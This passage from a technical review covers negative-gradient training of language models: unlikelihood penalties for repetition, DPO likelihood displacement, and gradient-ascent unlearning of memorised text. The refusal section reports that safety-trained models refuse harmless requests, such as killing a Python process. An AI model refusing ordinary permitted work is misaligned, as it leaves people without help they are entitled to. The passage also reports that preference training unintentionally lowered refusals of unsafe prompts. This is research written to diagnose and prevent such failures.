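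Later experiments found greater damage. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 with the token-level penalty at α = 1. Perplexity was 16.1, compared with 13.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. On Penn Treebank, a different corpus, it was 41.2 compared with 34.0. Both are increases of just over 20%. The penalty reduced repeated three-word sequences from 42% to 29% on Wikitext-103 and from 42% to 26% on Penn Treebank.

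Jiang and colleagues also got gibberish when they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with both penalties at the learning rate they used for the other methods. The model produced strings of unrelated words and runs such as "chin chin chin". They think the penalty had lowered the model's confidence in every word late in a passage, where repeats are most common, so that the most likely word was barely more likely than the others. A tenth of that learning rate avoided the problem, and repeated four-word sequences fell from 51% to 14%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.9. A fading push therefore makes severe damage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

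The paper's own alternative contrasts each recent token with the correct one and leaves all other logits alone. It reduced repeated four-word sequences to 0.8%, with a similar perplexity of 18.7 on long passages. But on passages of 50 tokens, perplexity rose from 26 to 64, compared with 27 under unlikelihood training. Leaving the other logits alone at each position evidently did not protect the model's predictions overall.

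### Penalising only the excess

Penalising repetition can cause problems in dialogue, because a good reply often reuses words from the conversation. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, tested this on Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one speaker draws on encyclopaedia passages. Human replies took 16% of their word sequences from the preceding context, and the baseline model's took 44%. A penalty on copied sequences reduced the model's figure to 23%, but perplexity rose from 8.3 to 8.8, and word overlap with the human reply fell from 0.368 to 0.346. A penalty only on repeats within the reply reduced them from 1.4% to the human rate of 0.1%, while perplexity did not change and overlap rose slightly. Humans in this dataset copy from the context but seldom repeat themselves within a reply, so only the penalty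 on copying from the context conflicted with good answers.

To correct the overuse of common words, Li and colleagues then penalised a word only when the model used it more often than people do, and increased the penalty with the size of the gap. On ConvAI2, a dataset of small talk, the most frequent words made up 49% of the baseline's output and 40% of human text. A moderate penalty reduced the model's share to 43% and raised perplexity from 11.4 to 12.5. A penalty ten times as heavy matched the human share but raised perplexity to 14.4.

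In the same paper, Li and colleagues penalised replies that contradicted an earlier sentence and trained normally on replies that did not. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 249, as intended. As a smaller side effect, the perplexity of one group of replies that agreed with the earlier sentence also rose, from 17.5 to 26.6. In a version of the test with whole conversations, the perplexity of consistent replies fell instead.

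*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) penalized a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters for phrases that it used more often than people did, according to a running count kept during training. In 100 conversations, the penalty reduced uses of "do you have" from 110 to 60 and "lot of fun" from 39 to 18. People used "do you have" only 6 times and never used "lot of fun". Judges found the model trained with the penalty more engaging in 54% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that stock phrases have little time to become annoying in short conversations.

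Xu and colleagues penalise repeated sentences rather than repeated words. They argue that token-level unlikelihood penalises even the repeats a text needs, such as names, set phrases and proverbs. By contrast, immediately repeated sentences make up only 0.02% of Wikitext-103. Their method, DITTO, copies a sentence many times and trains the model to give each copy a fixed fraction of the previous copy's probability. Training also includes ordinary text, so the model still learns when to reuse a name. Xu and colleagues report less repetition with no loss in perplexity.

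Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, made a similar correction for chatbots that receive a passage of background knowledge. About 48% of the words in human replies came from the passage, so penalising all of them would have been a mistake. They penalise only the most likely word from the passage at each step. They also give the penalty an extra weight of 1 + cos((1 − p)π), which falls from 2 at p = 1 to 0 at p = 0 and makes the push fade even faster.

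Reinforcement learning can replace the list of bad tokens with a score for the finished text. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) used one minus the share of repeated four-word sequences as the reward, and alternated reward-based updates with ordinary and sequence-level unlikelihood updates. On the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, greedy repetition was 1.3% with the reward and 2.4% with unlikelihood alone. Perplexity on held-out text was 13.2 with the reward and 13.3 without it, both better than the 13.8 of ordinary fine-tuning. Welleck and colleagues had found that the sequence-level penalty worsened perplexity by 17% on a model of the same size and the same dataset, so details of the training procedure seem to matter a great deal. The reward also treats every repeated sequence as bad, including legitimate repeats.

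Most of these results come from models with under a billion parameters and are now of historical interest. Other remedies act while the model is generating, without changing its weights. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), for example, describes blocking three-word sequences that have already appeared, which takes little compute but also removes legitimate repeats. Unlikelihood training was still in use in 2023, when Yang and colleagues built on it and the survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) listed it among the remedies for repetition. Its gradient has since reappeared in unlearning, where CE-U, the 2025 method that recomputes a renormalised target at every step, changes the logits exactly as the unlikelihood penalty on a single token does.

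## A refusal experiment that produced fewer refusals

Developers use preference training to make chat models refuse dangerous requests. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its refusal rate on a set of unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

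Razin and colleagues trace the drop to likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability during training meant to favour it. They define displacement as occurring when the training loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both fall, which DPO's margin-based loss allows. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

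### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in the simplest case they could construct. They took prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it would say a given statement, and limited each answer to one token. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on various ways of saying yes and no. Then they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred token and one rejected token.

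| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

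The figures are averages over up to ten runs with different prompts, excluding runs in which the loss rose at any step. The preferred token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability mostly went to other spellings of the preferred answer, such as "yes" with a space in front, which counts as a separate token. When the two had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer.

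These falls are the largest between any two training steps, so they can include temporary dips. In OLMo-1B, training for "No" over "Never" raised "Yes" by 0.40 on average in the first five steps. By step 25 that gain had disappeared, and "no" with a space in front was up by 0.90. In Gemma-2B, "No" ended the 100 steps 0.84 above its starting value, and affirmative answers were among the largest early gains in at most three of the ten runs. The switch to the opposite answer was therefore brief, and much clearer in OLMo-1B than in Gemma-2B.

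### Why the opposite word can gain

A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden state h (the features that the squeezing analysis kept frozen) and the token's output vector W. Razin and colleagues prove that DPO can never lower the preferred token's probability when h is frozen and there is one prompt with single-token responses, because the positive update cancels the squeeze. Squeezing alone therefore cannot explain the results in the table.

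The outcome can change once h moves. The gradient of log p(k) with respect to h is W(k) − Σ p(j)W(j). The sum is the same for the preferred and the rejected token, so it drops out when DPO subtracts one gradient from the other, and the hidden state moves along

W(preferred) − W(rejected).

If the output vectors stay fixed, the logit of any token z then changes by the step size times

W(z) · [W(preferred) − W(rejected)].

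In a toy example with invented two-number output vectors and a step size of 1, the preferred token "No" has the vector (−1, 0.2) and the rejected token "Never" has the vector (−1.2, 1). The hidden state moves by the first vector minus the second, which is (0.2, −0.8).

| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.2) | −0.36 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
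| Never | (−1.2, 1) | −1.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 0.68, so the loss falls as intended. But "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" more likely. The first number in each vector roughly encodes whether the answer is affirmative, and it is strongly negative for both "No" and "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels most of this shared value, but leaves a small push towards "Yes" because "Never" is slightly more negative.

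The starting probabilities also matter. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" had begun at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the first step would have raised "No" to 0.65, because "Never" had a lot of probability to lose. A second identical step would have lowered "No" to 0.61 and raised "Yes" to 0.31. Displacement can therefore begin after the preferred token has first gained probability, once the rejected token has little left.

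In the real models, Razin and colleagues split each difference vector into a part parallel to the preferred token's output vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16. For "Sure" and "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, the two were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67. Directions among output vectors often correspond to meanings, so a large step perpendicular to "No" may favour words that are unrelated to it or opposed to it.

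The toy example leaves out the training of the output vectors. The full derivation includes this training, which always pushes the preferred token's probability up. Displacement occurs only if the other terms outweigh this push. It is more likely when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar output vectors, and when tokens that are already likely have output vectors aligned with the difference between those two vectors.

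### A similarity score for whole responses

A longer response has a hidden state at every position, and these states affect displacement too. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺.

The score is zero if the two sums are identical, negative if they point in very different directions, and positive if S⁻ points the same way as S⁺ and is longer. A higher score should mean more displacement. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

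The score simplifies an exact formula for how fast the preferred response's log-probability changes. The formula multiplies each inner product between two hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which measures how well the output errors at the two positions agree. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to one because, on average, over 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets they tested. Up to three in ten terms may therefore have the wrong sign in the score.

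The theory behind the formula makes stronger assumptions. It treats every hidden state as a separate adjustable quantity, although the network computes them all from the same weights. It describes the rate of change at one instant under infinitely small steps, so it does not cover a whole training run. For responses of several tokens, it covers only training on a single pair. Razin and colleagues also say that for such responses it is hard to predict which other responses will gain probability, so a high score indicates displacement but not whether it is benign or catastrophic.

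Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, each higher-scoring group had more severe displacement than the one below it, for every model. The preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring group and lost a great deal in the highest-scoring group. Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits that turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had proposed in 2024, and the inner product of the two final hidden states.

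Some of this success may come from length. Nearly all inner products between hidden states are positive in current models (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response raises the score by adding more positive terms. One of Gemma-2B's highest-scoring pairs had a preferred response of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564, while one of Llama-3-8B's lowest-scoring pairs had 508 and 16. The groups therefore differed in length as well as in similarity. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that averages the hidden states instead of summing them.

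### Training the models to refuse

SORRY-Bench is a collection of prompts that a safe model should decline. Razin and colleagues used 435 of its 450 basic prompts and set aside 15% for testing, which left about 370 for training. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most of the prompts.

Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both had the same label, the reward model PairRM chose between them, though choosing at random gave similar results. Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. For most prompts, DPO therefore trained the model to favour one refusal over another, much as the earlier experiment had trained models to favour "No" over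 "Never".

The training lasted one epoch in batches of 32, or only about a dozen updates. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on the test prompts were similar. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by an average of 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. IPO, the variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed margin, lowered it even more, by 73.4 and 65.9.

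The learning rate may have made the damage larger than usual. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and kept the largest one at which the loss ended lower than it began. For both models, this was fifty times the rate in their single-token experiments.

The researchers also trained the models separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, by about as much as with the full dataset. The result for two refusals fits the theory well, since pushing down one refusal also pushes down others like it. The result for two non-refusals is harder to interpret. The theory explains why the preferred response, itself an unsafe answer, lost probability in these pairs, but not why refusals also became less common.

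### Choosing the data or changing the loss

Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. In the first, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, about 18 of the 370. Pairs with two responses of the same kind tend to score high, so this filter mostly removes them. In the second, they kept all the pairs and added an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss, −λ log π(y⁺), which directly rewards the preferred response. They set λ to whichever of three values gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

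They also ran DPO on "gold" pairs of responses written by various other models. In each pair, people had labelled one response a refusal and the other a non-refusal.

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
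| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the fine-tuning term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Both remedies prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering increased refusals more, even though the preferred responses still lost much of their probability after filtering, while the fine-tuning term made them more likely. Safety evidently depended on where the displaced probability went. If the rejected response is a harmful answer, probability that leaves one refusal can move to other refusals, which is harmless. A developer who monitored only the preferred responses' log-probability would have picked the less effective remedy.

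The filter has to discard most of the data to work. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. The comparison lacks a run on a random subset of the same size, so training on less data may account for part of the protection, though it would not by itself explain why refusals increased.

The gold pairs complicate the squeezing account, which predicts less damage from training on responses that the model wrote itself. In this experiment, training on the model's own responses did the damage, and training on the gold pairs, which other models wrote, did not. But the gold pairs were also more distinct from each other, and Razin and colleagues trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate, so the experiment does not show whether the difference came from who wrote the responses.

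Later work gives another reason not to rely on the fine-tuning term alone, because a model can keep its preferred responses about as probable as before and still get worse at other tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using DPO with such a term and with log-probabilities averaged per token. The probability of the preferred responses barely changed, and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected responses less probable. Accuracy fell by only 0.55 percentage points at extracting details from a filing and by 3.5 points at writing structured tool calls. But it fell by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories, a task that was not in the preference data. Yuan had no run without the fine-tuning term, so it is unclear which part of the loss function caused these drops.

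Two other papers from 2026 explore alternatives to discarding similar pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the DPO loss so that it resists displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* keeps pairs whose responses the model represents as similar, but uses them only as comparison signals about what people want, without training directly on the gap between the two responses.

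### Other explanations

Tajwar and colleagues suggested in 2024 that displacement may occur because a model lacks the capacity to fit all its preference data, or because training examples interfere with one another. The single-prompt experiments show that neither is necessary, since a model with eight billion parameters had only one example to fit and its preferred token still lost probability. They also rule out the earlier idea that displacement requires responses of several tokens.

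Rafailov and colleagues had suggested that the preferred token's probability falls because of the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. To test this, Razin and colleagues repeated the single-token experiments on models without that fine-tuning. The probability still fell, by 0.10 to 0.99. Training Gemma-2B to prefer "No" over "Never" again raised the probability of "Yes" in the first five steps, this time in seven of ten runs.

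These experiments show that displacement can occur without the proposed causes, but those causes may still make it worse. Razin and colleagues derive how this happens with many examples. Suppose one prompt's preferred answer is "No", and training on a second prompt favours "Sure" over "Perhaps". The two prompts share output vectors, so training on the second also raises "Sure" and lowers "Perhaps" as answers to the first. If "Sure" was already likelier than "Perhaps" on the first prompt, the net effect is to lower the probability of "No", even though the two examples don't contradict each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports similar interference between related responses when training on many pairs at once, and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. Ren's proposal that small decreases from thousands of other pairs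 add up also remains possible.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement always happens, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction-following. When a question has many good answers, probability can shift to many of them without harm. In mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful, and several groups had already found that DPO can lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

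### When refusals spread too far

Safety training can also fail in the opposite direction, by making a model refuse harmless requests. This usually results from ordinary fine-tuning on dangerous prompts paired with refusals. Such training raises the probability of a refusal without using a negative update, but its effect spreads through shared weights as a negative update's does.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how refusals spread between prompts using Ren and Sutherland's kernel similarity, which measures how strongly two prompts' logits depend on the same weights. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 dangerous prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused over 90% of dangerous prompts, but their refusal rate also rose above 20% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how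 to kill a Python process. The kernel similarity between the two kinds of prompt was high from the start of training to the end. For part of the run, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how hurricanes form.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the wording that leads safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video", and safety training links these to refusal too. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite dangerous training prompts to remove the harmful intent and keep the rest. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts before safety training and 71% afterwards, even though the training had also included ordinary requests with helpful answers. After training, it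 refused 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, so the effect weakened with distance from the training text, as other collateral damage does.

To fix this, they added the rewritten prompts to the training data with helpful answers. The table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 general-purpose ones from the Alpaca dataset, again for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Training | Refusals of school mathematics problems | Refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Unsafe SORRY-Bench prompts not refused |
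|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and rewritten prompts | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

A small set of examples close to the dangerous prompts reduced refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous far more than a large general set did, but it also weakened safety somewhat. The model still refused well over half of those harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues add a training stage before the safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of dangerous and merely dangerous-sounding prompts, so that refusals learned on the dangerous prompts carry over less to the harmless ones.

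## Erasing memorised passages

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, including names, addresses and phone numbers. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest way to remove such passages, which was to run gradient ascent on them until the model could no longer reproduce them. They reported little or no damage to the larger models they tested, partly because each run lasted only a dozen or so updates and partly because the main benchmarks did not detect some of the damage.

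### A dozen updates

The experiments used GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text from many sources. The passages came from a public challenge on extracting training data, which lists 15,000 passages of 200 tokens that are fairly easy to extract. Jang and colleagues drew 32 passages at random and put them in a single batch, so each pass through them updated the model once. They repeated this with five random draws.

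Training stopped once extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy had both fallen below the model's averages on 10,000 unseen passages. For extraction likelihood, the model receives the first part of a passage and continues it by greedy decoding. The score is the share of ten-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the rest of the passage, averaged over all possible lengths of that first part. Memorisation accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the passage's actual next token. On the unseen passages, extraction likelihood averaged 5 to 6% and memorisation accuracy averaged 30 to 34%.

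They measured damage on nine benchmarks of language understanding, common sense and science, and on four dialogue datasets, where the score is the word overlap between the model's replies and human replies.

| Parameters | Extraction likelihood | Memorisation accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Dialogue score | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9% to 1.0% | 77.4% to 27.4% | 43.4% to 39.9% | 9.4 to 2.6 | 17.2 |
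| 1.3 billion | 67.6% to 1.9% | 92.2% to 30.4% | 49.8% to 49.7% | 11.5 to 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4% to 1.6% | 93.4% to 31.0% | 52.3% to 51.9% | 11.5 to 11.1 | 10.8 |

The two larger models kept almost all of their benchmark accuracy. The smallest lost 3.5 points, which is more than it sounds, because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and random guessing would score about 31%. Dialogue scores fell more, by almost three quarters for the smallest model and about a quarter for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at unlearning.

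### Many passages at once

The next table gives average benchmark accuracy over five runs for different numbers of passages.

| Passages erased together | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 49.1% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 38.7% | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| 32 | 39.9% | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 35.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Erasing 128 passages at once harmed every model, and the smallest lost about four points with even four passages. Results also varied a lot with the choice of passages. After erasing 128, the largest model scored from 34.8% to 50.2%. In the worst run, its memorisation accuracy fell to 16.5%, half the stopping threshold, so the last update evidently overshot. But another run scored only 38.7% with hardly any overshoot.

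Jang and colleagues then split the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and erased one group after another. Benchmark accuracy hardly fell. The earlier groups stayed forgotten, and the later ones needed only one or two updates each. The researchers suggest that the later groups needed so few because the passages resemble one another. If so, erasing in groups may help less with unrelated passages.

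The number of updates does not explain the difference. Erasing 128 passages at once took 7.4 updates on average in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, fewer than a single group of 32 normally takes. A more likely reason is that averaging the gradients of many passages dilutes what is specific to each one and keeps what they share, which is mostly ordinary language. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

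### What the benchmarks missed

The Lambada benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when the final sentence alone is not enough to guess it. After the 1.3-billion-parameter model forgot 32 passages, its accuracy on Lambada rose from 57.4% to 67.5%, which looked like an outright improvement.

The 67.5% figure comes from the best of five runs and does not show that unlearning makes a model better in general. The average was 62.1%, and in one run accuracy fell to 50.9%. The best run also had the worst dialogue score of the five, 5.8 compared with 11.5 before unlearning. The largest model's best Lambada result and worst dialogue score also came from the same run. When Jang and colleagues erased eight passages at a time from a single source, average Lambada accuracy fell for all eight sources they tried. They propose no mechanism for the gain, though they compare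 it to earlier work in which forgetting and relearning improved image classifiers.

An appendix reports that perplexity on 500 held-out samples from the Pile rose from 17.8 to 577.6 for the smallest model, from 11.5 to 15.8 for the middle one and from 10.4 to 17.9 for the largest. The largest model's geometric mean probability for the correct next token therefore fell by 42%, although its benchmark accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Perplexity on the Pile rose more for the largest model than for the middle one, but on Wikipedia text it rose by 31% for the largest and 44% for the middle one.

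Benchmarks can miss such changes because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, so it stays the same if all the answers become less likely together. A benchmark also cannot show damage to an ability the model never had. The smallest model scored 57.6% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, both before unlearning and after most runs, probably because it gave the same answer to every question.

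Jang and colleagues believe that gradient ascent spreads probability more evenly across tokens without changing the top choice, but they did not measure this. The lower dialogue scores suggest that some top choices did change. The squeezing effect is another possible explanation, because perplexity also rises when probability concentrates on a wrong word.

### Most of a passage is ordinary language

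Gradient ascent on a passage pushes down the probability of every token in it, and most of those tokens are harmless. If a 200-token passage contains a ten-token address, 95% of the terms in the loss concern other text. TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors, includes the sentence "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." If the birthplace is the secret, there is no reason to suppress "was", "born" or "in", but the loss gives every token equal weight. The gradient for "in" after "was born" is much the same here as in any other biography, so by the dot-product rule the model gets worse at predicting that word elsewhere.

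Jang and colleagues' comparison of sources fits this account. They gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model ten updates on eight passages from one source at a time. Benchmark accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Enron emails, where a typical passage is a list of addresses, and by 4.5 points for patents, which consist of technical prose. However, the results varied widely between samples of patent passages, with final accuracy ranging from 38.8% to 48.4%.

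One remedy is to train the model only against the words that carry the secret. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, call their version Targeted Information Forgetting. They find the unwanted words either by having ChatGPT mark those that directly answer the question in each example, or by having DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, guess each word in turn from the rest of the text. Words that DistilBERT guesses correctly count as general, and the others count as unwanted.

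They tested this by erasing 5% of the TOFU authors in ten passes, using ChatGPT to mark the words. The table shows model utility, which combines performance on the remaining authors with real-world knowledge.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent on all words | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent on unwanted words | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Ascent on all words, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.43 | 0.56 |
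| Ascent on unwanted words, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Full Targeted Information Forgetting, no retain set | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Selecting the words preserved most of the larger model's utility but barely helped the smaller one. Gradient ascent still did not erase the text properly. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's outputs with those of a retrained model, using a statistical test whose p-value is near one when the two are indistinguishable. The p-value was at most 0.01 in every gradient ascent run.

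Selection alone falls short because the damage also spreads through shared weights. When Zhou and colleagues applied a gentler loss to the unwanted words only, the model's loss on the general words in the same sentences still rose. Their full method therefore adds ordinary training on those general words. It also replaces gradient ascent with the loss

−(2/β) · log σ(β · average of [z_ref − z]),

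where z is an unwanted token's logit, z_ref is its logit in the reference model, and the average runs over the unwanted tokens. This loss depends on no other logits, so at the output it pushes directly towards the renormalised distribution instead of raising the likeliest alternatives. The push also fades as the gap grows. With the full method, the p-value rose to 0.96 for the larger model and 0.54 for the smaller one.

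The method worked less well on long texts. On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles or the Harry Potter books, both the method and gradient ascent had zero utility without a retain set. With a retain set, the method scored 43.7 on questions about the retained news, compared with 54.6 for the original model. But it still scored 54.7 on the news it was supposed to forget, compared with 63.7 for the original model and 31.7 for a retrained model, so it preserved utility partly by forgetting less.

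Much of the later work looks for better ways to choose the tokens:

- *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) compares the predictions of two assistant models and selects tokens on which they differ sharply. It then applies gradient ascent to the five-token sequences around each one, to remove the whole phrase.
- Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by how uncertain the model is at that position, because informative words tend to be harder to predict than structural ones. This signal should be weaker for a passage the model knows by heart, since it is then confident about every word.
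- *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) ranks the tokens within each text by a combined importance score and either trains against the top fraction or weights each token by its score.
- *Learning What to Forget* (2026) looks for tokens whose suppression conflicts with preserving the retain set. It also reports that correct labels substantially improve the balance between forgetting and retention, though such labels are expensive or unavailable in practice.

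All of these methods work only if the secret is contained in identifiable words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that hazardous knowledge is often spread over many ordinary sentences instead.

### Text the model never memorised

People who ask for deletion cannot see what a model has memorised, so their requests may include facts it never learned. In the controlled test by Kim and colleagues, adding such facts to the forget set increased the damage to answers about other authors. They then examined three automatic ways of building a forget set for TOFU authors, and counted how many of the facts requested by each were missing from the model's TOFU training.

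| Source of the forget set | Facts never taught | Gradient similarity to the retain set | Rise in loss on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers from a language model's free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| Text that the target model wrote when prompted about the author | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Facts that the target model stated consistently | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The loss on the retain set was 0.45 beforehand. The similarity column gives the cosine between the gradient of the never-taught facts and that of the retain set, which is one when they point the same way. Similarity and damage were both higher for sets with a larger share of unknown facts. But the paper's main results for gradient ascent do not follow this order. The average probability of the retained answers was 0.527 after gradient ascent on the set with 91% unknown facts, and 0.368 after gradient ascent on the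 set with 68%. The three sets also differ in wording and content, so the share of unknown facts may not be the only cause.

The last row of the table shows Kim and colleagues' own remedy. They prompt the target model for information about a person, split its response into single claims, and ask follow-up questions. They sample five answers to each question and discard claims that the model does not reproduce consistently. The method keeps false claims that the model repeats reliably, because users would see those too.

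Leaving facts out of a request causes the opposite problem, because the model can retain them. In the controlled test, the model had also memorised facts about the targeted authors that were missing from the forget set. The probability of these facts fell to 0.624, only slightly below the 0.658 for facts about other authors. Forgetting the listed facts therefore did little to the omitted ones beyond the damage it also did to facts about other authors.

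Memorised text is easiest to remove safely when it is unusual. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German. They mixed random ten-character strings and extra sentence pairs into its training data, repeating them 1, 10 or 100 times. They then ran 16 gradient ascent updates on sets of 512 examples.

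Erasing the random strings barely affected translation quality, because they share few patterns with normal text. Erasing ordinary sentences reduced it quickly. The model also forgot similar sentences from its training data that were not in the forget set, but similar sentences it had never trained on were almost unaffected. The random strings were harder to forget than the ordinary sentences, and after 16 updates they were still more familiar to the model than new random strings.

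### When to stop

Jang and colleagues also recorded an earlier stopping point, when the passages had just become harder to extract from GPT-Neo than from the OPT model of the same size. OPT is a family of models whose training data contained fewer duplicated passages than GPT-Neo's, which makes memorisation less common.

| Parameters | Updates | Extraction likelihood | Memorisation accuracy | Dialogue score | Perplexity on the Pile |
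|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 11.0 | 3.7% | 50.1% | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 8.0 | 11.0% | 62.2% | 11.6 | 15.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 13.0% | 66.0% | 12.5 | 11.3 |

For the smallest model, about six more updates raised perplexity from 34 to 578. Its extraction likelihood was already below the 5.0% threshold, so those updates served only to reduce memorisation accuracy. That measure counts every word, including ordinary ones that a model would predict correctly without having seen the passage. Lowering it to the average for unseen text can therefore do unnecessary harm, especially if the passage is predictable, like a software licence.

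The larger models had a trade-off between forgetting and dialogue performance. At the earlier point they had lost nothing in dialogue, but their extraction likelihood was still roughly twice the average for unseen text. Baluta and colleagues also found that a full pass over the ordinary sentences made them less likely than they were under a model that had never seen them. Stopping sooner left their perplexities closer to that model's.

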